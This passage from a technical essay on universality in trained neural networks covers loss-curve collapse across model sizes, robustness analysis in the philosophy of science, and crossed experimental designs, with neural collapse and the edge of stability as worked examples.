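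Training takes about 6tp arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a network that is 1 percent larger has to train on about 1 percent less data. At the best balance, the loss removed by the extra weights equals the loss added by the missing data:

u t^(−u) = v p^(−v)

This means that t^(−u) = r p^(−v), where r = v/u. After a fraction x of training, the data term is x^(−u) times its final value. The normalized loss is therefore

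ℓ(x) = [r x^(−u) p^(−v) + p^(−v)] / [r p^(−v) + p^(−v)] = (r x^(−u) + 1) / (r + 1)

The size p has canceled, so the collapse is exact. If u = v = 1/3, the common curve is (x^(−1/3) + 1)/2. One eighth of the way through training, x^(−1/3) is 2, so every network has a normalized loss of 1.5.

The cancellation works only if researchers subtract the right L₀. Suppose their estimate is 0.05 too low, and two networks have p^(−v) equal to 0.10 and 0.05. The 0.05 error stays in both the numerator and the denominator of the normalized loss. At x = 1/8, the first network's normalized loss is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05)/(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 1.40, and the second's is 0.20/0.15 = 1.33.

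| Value subtracted from the loss | Normalized loss at x = 1/8 if p^(−v) = 0.10 | Normalized loss at x = 1/8 if p^(−v) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| L₀ − 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| L₀ + 0.05 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Nothing, when L₀ = 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The cancellation also requires the amount of data to grow at the right rate. In this example, the larger network has eight times as many weights and should train on eight times as many tokens. If it trains on 8^1.2 times as many, its curve falls from 1.50 to 1.47 at x = 1/8, a shift in the same direction as the one Qiu and colleagues saw in chess. But a collapse doesn't show that the networks trained on the optimal amount of data, because the curves also coincide if every network trains on eight times that amount. The new common curve has a value of 1.33 at x = 1/8.

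The formula no longer fits once the learning rate changes during training. To explain why the curves still collapse, the team modeled the extra loss caused by gradient noise, the random variation between batches. This extra loss shrinks as the learning rate falls. With one fitted constant, they predicted the image transformers' loss curves well across several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. They also found that the ratio of gradient noise to reducible loss depended on the point in training (x) but hardly on model size (p). Changing the schedule therefore multiplies the curves of all sizes by about the same factor at each point in training, so they still collapse.

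### What a tight collapse leaves open

Agreement between the curves near the end of training is weak evidence, because dividing each curve by its own final value makes them all equal 1 at the end. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with a constant learning rate, the power law for the final losses also fixes the curves' slope at that point. In the example above, the reducible loss falls as the compute to the power −1/6, and the common curve has a slope of −1/6 at x = 1.

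Curves with different shapes are hardest to tell apart late in training, which is when supercollapse appears. If both exponents were 0.30 instead of 1/3, the common curve would be 4.5 percent lower at x = 1/8 but only 0.2 percent lower at x = 0.9.

The collapse deviation can also fall below the noise floor when the average curves for different sizes differ. Dividing by a run's own final loss removes much of its noise, because a run with an unusually high loss late in training tends to finish high too. Suppose the reducible loss varies by 1 percent between seeds, both at some late point and at the end, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. The normalized loss at that point then varies by √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45 percent. If the average curves for different sizes also differ with a standard deviation of 0.8 percent, the collapse deviation is √(0.45² + 0.8²), or 0.92 percent, below the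 noise floor of 1 percent.

A fairer comparison would use the variation between seeds after normalization, which is 0.45 percent in this example. Qiu and colleagues separate seed differences from size differences in their theory and assume that seed differences dominate. Their formula for how the remaining noise should shrink fits the measured deviations well across many schedules, which supports this assumption for their networks.

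The value subtracted from the loss, L₀, leaves more room for error. In the last row of the table above, nothing is subtracted, and the two networks differ by only about 2 percent, compared with 5 percent when L₀ is slightly wrong. The difference is smaller only because the irreducible loss now makes up most of both numbers. One network is 0.053 above its end point and the other 0.028, so their shapes differ by almost a factor of two. Subtracting a large negative number would make any set of curves look nearly flat and identical. Researchers should therefore estimate L₀ separately, or at least limit its range, instead of choosing whatever value brings the curves closest together.

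A collapse is also weak evidence about what happens inside the networks. Any family of curves that follows the two power laws in the right balance will collapse, whatever produced it. Qiu and colleagues demonstrated this by generating curves from the formula, without training any networks. Two architectures could learn by different mechanisms and still have the same u and v.

### Larger models and other kinds of training

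Qiu and colleagues called for tests on larger models with more practical training recipes. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, ran such tests at the chip company Cerebras on language models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. They changed width, depth, batch size and weight decay along with model size. The curves collapsed when three things matched:

- the learning-rate schedule;
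- the number of training tokens per weight;
- the optimizer's timescale, 1/(ηλT), which is roughly the share of training over which it averages its updates. Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and T the number of steps.

The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models did not collapse. Those models differed in both tokens per weight and timescale, so this failure fits the explanation.

The match was not perfect in Cerebras's own models either. At 234 tokens per weight, the larger models' curves drifted away from the others late in training. Their training loss improved more than projected, while their held-out loss stayed close to the projections.

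The common curve helped reveal a fault in one training run. A model with 1.8 billion weights began to depart from the curve about 60 percent of the way through training, but its raw loss did not visibly rise until after 90 percent. Bergsma and colleagues traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. After they fixed the code and restarted from an earlier point, the run followed the curve closely.

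Bergsma and colleagues found that their curves aligned best when they subtracted nothing from the loss, whereas Qiu and colleagues got the best collapse by subtracting L₀. Bergsma's team left the reason to future work. Part of the reason may be that leaving in the irreducible loss compresses all the differences.

Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Abra*, extended the result to text-to-image diffusion models. They trained three sizes, from 60 million to 250 million weights, with four seeds each. After the first 15 percent of training, the collapse deviation stayed at or below the noise floor. This is useful evidence from a different objective and kind of data, but the test was not very demanding. The loss was so noisy that the team had to smooth both quantities with a moving average. The test also failed to distinguish the smallest model, which the team had excluded from their scaling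 law because it was a clear outlier.

Curves also collapse when networks all train on the same multiple of the optimal amount of data, so the collapse does not establish the team's conclusion that their models were trained optimally or nearly so. Their direct comparison of losses at different training lengths is better evidence for that conclusion.

Bu, Han and colleagues at Meta published the largest study so far, *Universal scaling law*, in November 2026. They trained language models and models that handle both text and images, with up to 14 billion weights. They added a second adjustment, which leaves out an early stretch of training, and chose both this stretch and the value subtracted from the loss to bring the curves as close together as possible. Leaving out the early stretch reduced the average squared mismatch by a factor of 27 to 220 in one set of experiments. The curves also collapsed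 at suboptimal learning rates.

Two fitted adjustments could improve the collapse without reflecting any real shared behavior, so predicting new runs is a stronger test. Bu and colleagues used models with 1.2 billion to 4.2 billion weights to predict the loss curve of a model with 7 billion. The average error was 0.16 percent, compared with 1.06 percent under the original rule of Qiu and colleagues.

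They also predicted the loss curve of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion weights, using much smaller models and the first three of its 95 saved checkpoints. The model used about 130 times as much compute as the next-largest one, and the predicted final loss was within 0.3 percent of the actual value. Most of that loss is irreducible, so the error is about 2 percent of the reducible part. The forecast is still impressive, and it shows that collapse across sizes can hold far beyond the small networks in which Qiu and colleagues found it.

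| Study | Networks | Value subtracted from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Small transformers and perceptrons | L₀ from a scaling law |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Language models | Nothing |
| Chickering and colleagues | Text-to-image diffusion models | L₀ from a scaling law |
| Bu and colleagues | Language models and models for text and images | A value fitted to align the curves |

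### Many setups, many curves

In all these studies, the main collapse is between networks of different sizes that share an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe. Finding such a collapse in many setups shows that the phenomenon is common, but not that the setups share the same curve. If transformers had exponents u = v = 1/3 and another architecture had u = v = 1/6, each family would collapse perfectly, but at x = 1/8 the transformer curve would equal 1.50 and the other curve 1.21.

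The curves differ in practice. Qiu and colleagues found a separate common curve for each learning-rate schedule, and they say that different datasets, architectures and training algorithms also lead to different curves. They compare this to magnets, where changing the arrangement of the atoms can change the curve of magnetization against temperature. Bu and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the curve, and the formula explicitly includes the schedule. They also reanalyzed models trained on 25 datasets and found a collapse across ten sizes for each dataset, but this does not show whether the 25 curves match.

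D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, report another kind of collapse with the same limitation. For different amounts of training data, they plotted test error against a measure of the size of a network's weights, which grows during training. They rescaled each curve by its lowest error and the weight size at which that error occurred. With enough data, the curves collapsed for convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on three image datasets. They plotted each pairing of architecture and dataset separately, and the exponents depended on the details of training. A single-layer perceptron trained with squared error instead of logistic loss showed no such scaling.

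Bergsma and colleagues come closest to a comparison across setups. They plotted two groups of their language models together, with the same number of tokens per weight and similar optimizer timescales. The groups differed in training text, vocabulary, context length, the rule for scaling their settings, and some architectural details. The team reported that the curves "loosely collapse," which suggests that those differences have only a modest effect on the curve. But they judged the match from the plot, subtracted nothing from the loss, and compared only transformers of a similar design, all trained with the same optimizer.

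A proper test for architectures would train at least two clearly different ones, each in several sizes and with several seeds. All the networks would use the same data and schedule, and each would train for the same multiple of its architecture's optimal length. The researchers would estimate L₀ from the final losses and then leave it alone. At each point in training, the variance of the normalized loss then splits into three parts:

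total variance = between architectures + between sizes of one architecture + between seeds of one size

Showing that the architectures share a curve requires the difference between their average curves to stay within a tolerance set in advance, including early in training, when their shapes differ most. A small total variance is not enough if most runs come from one architecture. The researchers should also check that their test can detect a known difference, for example by including networks trained with another schedule. The evidence would be stronger still if the common curve from one architecture could be used to predict complete loss curves for the other.

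## Robustness analysis: what agreement among different systems can confirm

A loss curve shared by two architectures would be better evidence for a general law than a curve shared by two sizes of one architecture. Since the 1960s, biologists and philosophers of science have tried to explain why agreement among different systems should be stronger evidence than agreement among similar ones. They study robustness analysis, which tests whether a result still holds when researchers change the assumptions or systems that produce it. Most of the debate concerns mathematical models in fields such as ecology and climate science, and only some of its conclusions apply to trained networks.

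### Independent lies

In population biology, any model simple enough to solve leaves out much of the biology, so its results may come from the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed studying each problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one model.

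Levins also described two models that agreed for the wrong reason. One was the standard equation for a single population, and the other covered many species of predators and prey. Both implied that a species that can reproduce faster would have a smaller average population. Levins traced this to an unintended feature of the models, in which a high growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster. Adding deaths from outside predators to the simpler model could reverse the result.

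### The Volterra principle

The philosopher Michael Weisberg turned Levins's idea into a procedure with four steps. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates it with a simple model of V prey and P predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b measures how well they turn captured prey into offspring. Both populations rise and fall in endless cycles, with averages of

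P̂ = r/a and V̂ = m/(ab)

If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the populations average 10 predators and 10 prey. Suppose a pesticide harms both species, lowering r to 0.8 and raising m to 0.7. The averages become 8 predators and 14 prey, so the pesticide benefits the prey. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle.

The four steps are:

1. **Find a common result.** If the environment can support only a limited number of prey, the endless cycles disappear, but the pesticide still benefits the prey. With a limit of 100, the averages change from 9 predators and 10 prey to about 7 and 14. The principle also holds in a model where predators can eat only so much.
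2. **Find the common structure that produces it.** In these models, the growth rate of the prey mainly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mainly controls the number of prey. Linking this structure to the result gives what Weisberg calls a robust theorem: other things being equal, if two populations control each other in this way, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators.
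3. **Interpret the mathematics.** Theorists decide what the terms of the equations stand for in real ecosystems.
4. **Look for conditions under which the theorem fails.** With enough of these tests, theorists may be able to replace "other things being equal" with a list of specific exceptions.

A robust theorem has the same form as a universality claim that states its conditions. Qiu and colleagues' work on loss curves fits robustness analysis well. They found a common collapse, traced it to two power laws, and identified training settings that break it. A robust theorem does not show that its condition holds in any particular lake or network, so researchers still have to check.

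### Three kinds of robustness

In 2008 Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman distinguished parameter, structural and representational robustness. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, explain the differences, which have rough counterparts in trained networks:

| Kind | What researchers change | Predators and prey | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Numerical settings | Growth and death rates | Width, learning rate, weight decay |
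| Structural | Particular assumptions or parts | A limit on the number of prey | Normalization, attention, residual connections |
| Representational | The whole framework | Simulated individual animals instead of equations for populations | A different kind of learner, or a formula that replaces training |

The seed corresponds most closely to the starting numbers of predators and prey. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer is a large structural change, but researchers usually train both by gradient descent. Wang and colleagues' formula for diffusion models comes closer to representational robustness because it produced images resembling those of trained networks without any training.

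Houkes and colleagues suggest that representational tests may be most useful when they fail. When one team used a different framework to rebuild a model of how scientists learn from one another, it could not reproduce the earlier results, which helped it identify the assumptions responsible for the difference. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues removed normalization and residual connections from image classifiers, the runs stopped following the same path, which suggests that the shared path depended on those components.

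### Can agreement among false models confirm anything?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that comparing models with one another involves no new data. They considered three situations, in which a theorist knows that at least one of the models is true, knows that all of them are false, or knows neither. Agreement guarantees a true result only in the first situation, and modelers are rarely in it.

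Houkes and colleagues give the example of a simulated city in which residents look at their neighbors within a certain distance before deciding whether to move. A result might hold whatever distance the modeler chooses, but this is a reason to believe it about a real city only if one of those versions of the model is likely to describe the city correctly.

Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that observation is used first to choose the assumptions the models share and later to test their predictions. Weisberg concedes more than Levins, arguing that robustness analysis identifies promising hypotheses but does not confirm them. In his view, support for those hypotheses comes from the mathematical framework's success in describing similar systems. Lehtinen (2016) accepts in *Allocating Confirmation with Derivational Robustness* that robustness adds no direct evidence, but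 argues that evidence for a model's other results can support the robust result indirectly.

In 2011 Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued that modelers can replace some of their false assumptions but never all of them, so a result may always depend on those that remain. For example, one model of forest growth assumed that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one. The modeler showed that the result did not depend on this assumption, but did not test other false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

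Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, replied that every model contains false assumptions, so by this standard no model could represent a real cause. In their view, confidence comes in degrees. It can grow each time a result still holds after a doubtful assumption is replaced, if the models' shared assumptions are reasonably realistic. They agree that robustness analysis cannot replace empirical tests.

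### What would make models independent?

Orzack and Sober also complained that nobody had explained what it means for models to be independent. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, considers this their real criticism and argues that the replies from Levins and Weisberg missed it. Models that contradict each other cannot be logically independent, because if one is true the other must be false. Their results are also unlikely to be statistically independent, because models with a common assumption tend to share its consequences.

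The philosopher William Wimsatt gave an argument in 1981 for the value of independence. Suppose five models each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if half of each model's risk comes from code that all five share, that probability is about 10 percent, more than 300 times as high.

Climate modeling centers often borrow components from one another, such as ocean or atmosphere code, so the same error can appear in several models with different names. As with related neural networks, the effective number of independent climate models is therefore smaller than the total number of models.

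Tracing shared code solves only part of the problem. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) notes that climate models typically divide the world into cells 50 to 100 kilometers wide, too coarse to capture clouds directly, so each model has to approximate them. Two models that differ mainly in how they treat clouds may test a prediction better than two that differ only in less important ways.

In 2012 James Justus criticized an attempt to treat climate models themselves as independent evidence for an assumption they share. Including an assumption in a model does not provide evidence for it. The models also contradict one another in other respects, so they cannot all be true, and the probability of the assumption given that they are all true is undefined. In *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021), Harris avoided both problems by treating the models' results as the evidence, but argued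 that those results are still not independent.

Harris explains why with an example about bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person's weight probably caused all the readings. But real predators don't affect what a set of equations implies. Even for someone who already knows that pesticides benefit real prey, the first model to give this result would be a reason to expect the same result from a second model with the same core assumption.

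Kuorikoski and colleagues propose a less demanding standard, under which two simplifications are independent if modelers have no prior reason to expect them to affect the result in the same way. For example, economists can assume that transport costs rise in proportion to distance, or that part of a shipment "melts" on the way. Under either assumption, their models predict that businesses will cluster when transport is cheap, market power is strong and large-scale production saves a lot of money. Harris objects that models usually share many other simplifications, so their results may still be related.

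### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that scientists do not need independence in any of these senses, and illustrates this with Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first suspected that their unusual shape and size caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. A vital force in living matter was another possible cause, but powdered minerals also moved. In 1905 Einstein explained the motion as the effect of molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin later cited the variety of these experiments in support of this explanation.

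Brown's experiments had much in common, so a problem with the water or the method of suspending the particles could have affected many of them. They were persuasive because each ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had not. Schupbach generalizes from this that a new case supports an explanation H if H predicts that the result will appear again and a remaining rival H′ predicts that it will not. The new case can otherwise be almost identical to the earlier ones.

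A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an image classifier has formed detectors for a certain kind of edge. H says that ordinary photographs lead networks to form these detectors. H′ says that they form only because software had sharpened the training photographs. A researcher considers the two explanations equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes's rule, each new result multiplies the odds by

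Pr(result | H) / Pr(result | H′)

Both explanations predict that other networks trained on sharpened photographs will have the detectors. If the probability that such a network has them is 0.98 under H and 0.96 under H′, each one found with the detectors multiplies the odds of H over H′ by only 1.02. If the probabilities for a network trained on unsharpened photographs are 0.98 and 0.05, finding the detectors in that network multiplies the odds by 19.6.

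| New evidence | Odds of H to H′ | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ten networks trained on sharpened photographs, all with the detectors | 1.23 to 1 | 55% |
| One network trained on unsharpened photographs, with the detectors | 19.6 to 1 | 95% |
| One network trained on unsharpened photographs, without the detectors | 1 to 47.5 | 2% |

About 144 more networks trained on sharpened photographs would provide as much support as the one network that has the detectors after training on unsharpened photographs. This assumes that the networks' results are independent given the correct explanation. The unsharpened photographs must also match the sharpened ones in other respects. If they came from a different collection, missing detectors could be due to the collection instead of the lack of sharpening.

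The true explanation may also be one that nobody has thought of. Suppose the researcher assigns a probability of 40 percent to H, 40 percent to H′ and 20 percent to an unknown alternative, then finds the detectors in the unsharpened network. This result is certain under H and impossible under H′. If it has a 50 percent chance under the alternative, the probability of H rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10), or 80 percent. If it is certain under the alternative, the probability of H rises only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67 percent, and that of the alternative rises from 20 to 33 percent.

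Schupbach shows that H gains the most support when the eliminated rival was initially plausible and fit the earlier evidence well. Even a very unusual new network adds little if it only rules out an explanation that nobody took seriously.

The same kind of test can expose a false result. Early electron microscope images showed bag-shaped structures inside bacteria, which biologists called mesosomes. The structures were absent when biologists prepared the samples by other methods, which showed that the original preparation had created them. More images of samples prepared the original way would still have shown mesosomes.

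### Trained networks are the systems under study

Levins's models are simplified descriptions, so what their equations imply about predators is true of real predators only if the equations describe them well enough. A trained network, by contrast, is itself one of the systems that a universality claim covers. If ten networks form edge detectors, researchers have observed the behavior in ten of those systems. Orzack and Sober's objection that agreement involves no data therefore does not apply, and researchers do not have to justify inferring a true conclusion from several false models.

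This difference also makes Schupbach's account easier to apply. Harris accepts the account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many groups of models. Suppose two climate models represent clouds in incompatible ways, and both predict strong warming. The real climate's sensitivity explains their agreement only if both models are good enough to capture it.

If two climate models represent clouds differently and at most one representation can be good enough, their agreement cannot be explained by both being good enough. If the difference between the representations does not matter, both models were bound to give the same answer, so the second model does not rule out any other explanation. Neural networks avoid this dilemma because a hypothesis about how photographs affect training can directly explain what researchers find inside the networks.

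Most of Weisberg's procedure still works for networks, but the steps involve different tasks:

| Step | Predator–prey models | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Find a common result | Derive it from several sets of equations | Measure it in several networks |
| Find the structure that produces it | Often possible by mathematics alone | Usually requires adding or removing the suspected cause |
| Interpret the mathematics | Match the terms to real animals | Unnecessary if the claim is about measured behavior |
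| Look for failures | Change the models' assumptions | Train networks under new conditions |

The second step is often the hardest for neural networks, because networks that agree usually have many things in common that could explain the agreement. Researchers can test whether shared training images explain it, for example, by training networks on separate sets of photographs.

Collections of released models are poorly suited to isolating a single rival explanation. Ryan O'Loughlin pointed out in 2021 that comparing climate models rarely does this because they differ in so many ways at once, and the same is true of the 162 vision models that Mahner and colleagues compared. If a convolutional network and a transformer share a feature, convolution is not necessary for it. But if the transformer lacks the feature, the cause could be its architecture, training data or objective.

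Levins's original problem arises again when researchers use one kind of network to learn about another. Small transformers that add numbers are the systems under study in a claim about modular addition, but only simplified stand-ins in a claim about large language models. Even if many of these small transformers agree, they may do so because of something that large models lack, such as a tiny vocabulary or a task with a single exact answer. Theories of infinitely wide networks have the same limitation.

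Researchers therefore need to test such claims on the larger systems too. Bu and colleagues' forecast for a model with 2.8 trillion weights was convincing because they could compare it with that model's actual loss curve.

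## Varying architecture, data and objective systematically

Released models differ in too many ways at once to show which factor causes a difference in their behavior. Similar behavior can also mislead, because the effects of two factors may cancel out. Experimenters can separate the effects of architecture, data and objective with a crossed design, training every architecture on every dataset with every objective and using several seeds for each combination.

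### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers train two architectures on two collections of images. They score each network from 0 to 100 on how much it relies on shape instead of texture, and average the scores of four seeds for each combination:

| | Photographs | Drawings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Transformer | 80 | 62 | 71 |
| Average | 70 | 46 | |

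A main effect is the average effect of changing one factor. Here it is 26 points for architecture (71 − 45) and 24 points for data (70 − 46). Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other. The convolutional network drops 30 points when photographs are replaced with drawings, but the transformer drops only 18, so the interaction is 12 points.

Some of these differences could be seed noise. If runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 4 points, each average of four runs has a standard error of 2, and so does each main effect. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is 4. The 12-point interaction is therefore three standard errors from zero and probably real. With one run per combination, it would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the researchers would have no repeated runs from which to estimate the noise.

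Suppose a team tests only one diagonal of the table, with the convolutional network trained on photographs and the transformer on drawings. Architecture and data both matter a lot, but their effects cancel here, giving scores of 60 and 62, so the team might report that the behavior is universal. A second team that tests the other diagonal finds a gap of 50 points but cannot tell whether architecture, data or both produced it.

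Small main effects don't establish a universality claim either. If switching to a transformer raised the score by 20 points on photographs and lowered it by 20 on drawings, the main effect of architecture would be zero. Researchers therefore have to check that every combination of architecture, data and objective falls within the tolerance.

The effect of the training objective can depend on the architecture. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) tracked how closely vision networks matched activity in the primate visual system as they trained. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, followed a similar course under different objectives, while a small transformer's course depended much more on the objective. An experiment with ResNet-50 alone would have suggested that the objective hardly matters.

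The number of training runs in a crossed design grows quickly, and three architectures, three datasets, three objectives and five seeds already require 135. Researchers can cut this to 45 by choosing nine combinations in which each architecture meets each dataset and each objective once, but then they cannot separate main effects from interactions. Some combinations are also impossible, since a network cannot learn to match pictures with captions if the dataset has no captions.

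### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, crossed two of the three factors. They studied image classifiers that continue training after they have stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class gathered ever more tightly around the class's average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine between any two of

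−1/(C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. The weights of the final layer lined up with the class averages, so the network in effect chose the class with the nearest average. The team named this pattern neural collapse.

Papyan and colleagues trained three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, which makes 21 combinations. They trained 480 networks in all, using 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination, but kept only the network with the lowest test error from each, so the 480 networks do not count as separate confirmations.

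The depth of each architecture was also chosen to suit the dataset, so "ResNet" meant 18 layers for handwritten digits and 152 for ImageNet. The objective and optimizer did not vary, and the classes were always equal in size. All three architectures were convolutional.

### Why a predicted number is a harder test

Many arrangements of class averages would count as "well separated," but only one has equal lengths and equal angles with the stated cosine. That cosine is −0.5 for three classes, which puts the averages 120 degrees apart, and about −0.11 for ten. Such an exact prediction is easier to refute than a claim that two networks are similar, which can be loose enough to fit almost any result.

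Researchers should still check how much of the number follows from the definition. Measured from the overall average, the averages of equally large classes always add up to zero. If they all have length 1, then

0 = ‖m₁ + m₂ + … + m_C‖² = C + C(C − 1) × (average cosine)

The average cosine is therefore −1/(C − 1) whenever the class averages have equal length, even if some pairs are much closer than others. The theory's testable prediction is that the cosine of every pair approaches this value.

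The edge of stability is a better test because experimenters can change the predicted number. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, studied full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. They measured sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction.

The loss ½ax², where a is the curvature, shows why sharpness should matter. Each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With a = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, so each step ends farther away. The boundary between the two cases is a = 2/η.

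In real networks, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness usually rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss kept falling, though unevenly. When they lowered the learning rate during training, raising 2/η from 200 to 300, sharpness rose again until it reached the new value.

They also tested two kinds of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. If β is the strength of the momentum, the predicted boundaries are

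Polyak: (2 + 2β)/η

Nesterov: (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η)

With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 without momentum, so the first method should raise the plateau and the second should lower it. In the experiments, sharpness leveled off at the predicted values for both methods, and it is hard to think of another explanation that would predict the same numbers.

The main experiment paired each of 11 fully connected and convolutional networks with each of two loss functions on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most other tasks used only one architecture each, such as a transformer for text. This design would normally confound the effects of architecture and data. But each network's learning rate determined its own predicted value, so the two effects would have had to cancel by just the right amount every time to match the prediction.

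### What later work changed

Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that their rule applies only to full-batch training, which people almost never use. With small random batches, sharpness does not always settle, and nobody can predict its value from the training settings. Simon and colleagues describe later progress on the full-batch case. In 2022 Damian and colleagues explained how the oscillations push a network toward flatter regions, which keeps sharpness near the boundary. In 2025 Jeremy Cohen and others extended the prediction from one number to the whole path of the weights during training, for several full-batch optimizers. A similar account of small-batch training is still incomplete.

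Simon and colleagues mention a regularity related to neural collapse that He and Su reported in language models in 2025, in which each layer reduces a measure of next-token prediction error by about the same factor. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse seen on training images did not carry over to test images, and that in several settings stronger collapse in training went with worse test performance. Neural collapse can therefore be real without explaining why networks do well on new images, which Papyan and colleagues had hoped it might explain.

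### Looking for counterexamples

The factors that an experiment held fixed are good places to look for exceptions. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) varied the optimizer and found that networks trained with Adam showed neural collapse, while those trained with AdamW did not. Both optimizers adapt the step size for each weight and apply weight decay, but Adam adds the decay to the gradient before adapting the step, while AdamW applies it separately.

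The researchers then moved gradually between Adam and AdamW while keeping the total weight decay at 0.0005. They concluded that how Adam applies weight decay was critical for the collapse. All versions had similar validation accuracy, so poor training doesn't explain the exceptions. AdamW is also a standard choice for training transformers, so the exception involves a common setup. Papyan and colleagues could not have found it because they used the same optimizer throughout.

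Deliberately searching for exceptions is especially valuable when they are rare, because random sampling can easily miss them. Researchers can use a theory of what causes the behavior to choose the designs most likely to lack it. If they find no exception, they should report what they varied and whether the same search can find a known exception.

### Predicting a new family

Researchers can also set aside a whole model family and predict its behavior from the others before testing it. Mahner and colleagues ran a useful check by recomputing their scores without whole families, but the models were already in their collection.

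A prediction based on a few families is often too vague to be a hard test. Suppose k families have an average score of m, and their individual averages have a standard deviation of s. If a new family is a random draw from the same normal distribution, its average should fall, 95 percent of the time, within

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

where t depends on the number of families. With four families, m = 0.60 and s = 0.05, the range is 0.42 to 0.78. With ten families it is 0.48 to 0.72.

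A theory can do much better. The value 2/η is derived from gradient descent on a quadratic function and wasn't fitted to any network, so every new architecture tests it as a held-out family would.

### How different should the architectures be?

On Schupbach's account, two architectures are different enough if they differ in the feature that, under a rival explanation, produces the shared behavior. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet connect their layers differently, but all three are convolutional, and the versions that Papyan and colleagues trained all used batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages over a batch. Comparing these networks therefore could not rule out that neural collapse requires convolution or batch normalization. A test of a claim about vision networks in general should include at least one network without convolution.

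Comparisons are also more informative when the architectures differ measurably before training. According to *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, convolutional networks match the primate visual system better than transformers do early in training. If the two later reached the same score, training would have removed that difference. Networks that already agree when their weights are random provide no evidence that training made them alike.

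Hybrid architectures can help locate the cause of a behavior, though they are less useful for showing that it is widespread. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and Swin is a transformer with some of the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks. If a behavior appears in ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt but not in older convolutional networks, the borrowed features may be the cause. Such comparisons require tuning each architecture separately, since the effects of poor settings can look like effects of architecture.

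### Data, objective or architecture?

Researchers disagree about which factor matters most for the representations of vision models. Conwell and colleagues (2024) emphasized training data. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, favored the training objective. Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, called architectural family the primary predictor. All three studies used released models but measured different outcomes.

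| Study | Models | Outcome | Main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conwell and colleagues, 2024 | A large, varied collection | Match with brain activity | Training data |
| Ciernik and colleagues | 64 models, compared on 23 datasets | Whether the pattern of similarities between models stays the same on other test images | Objective |
| Sirikova and Chan | About ten models, compared on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Direct similarity between models | Architecture |

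Two networks can match the brain equally well and still differ from each other. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that keeping fewer than ten of a network's most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. Architectures could therefore differ in all their other dimensions without affecting the outcome Conwell and colleagues measured. Even for brain activity, it is not settled which factors matter most. An earlier study, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell et al., 2021), found that removing convolution made little difference but that the training task had clear effects.

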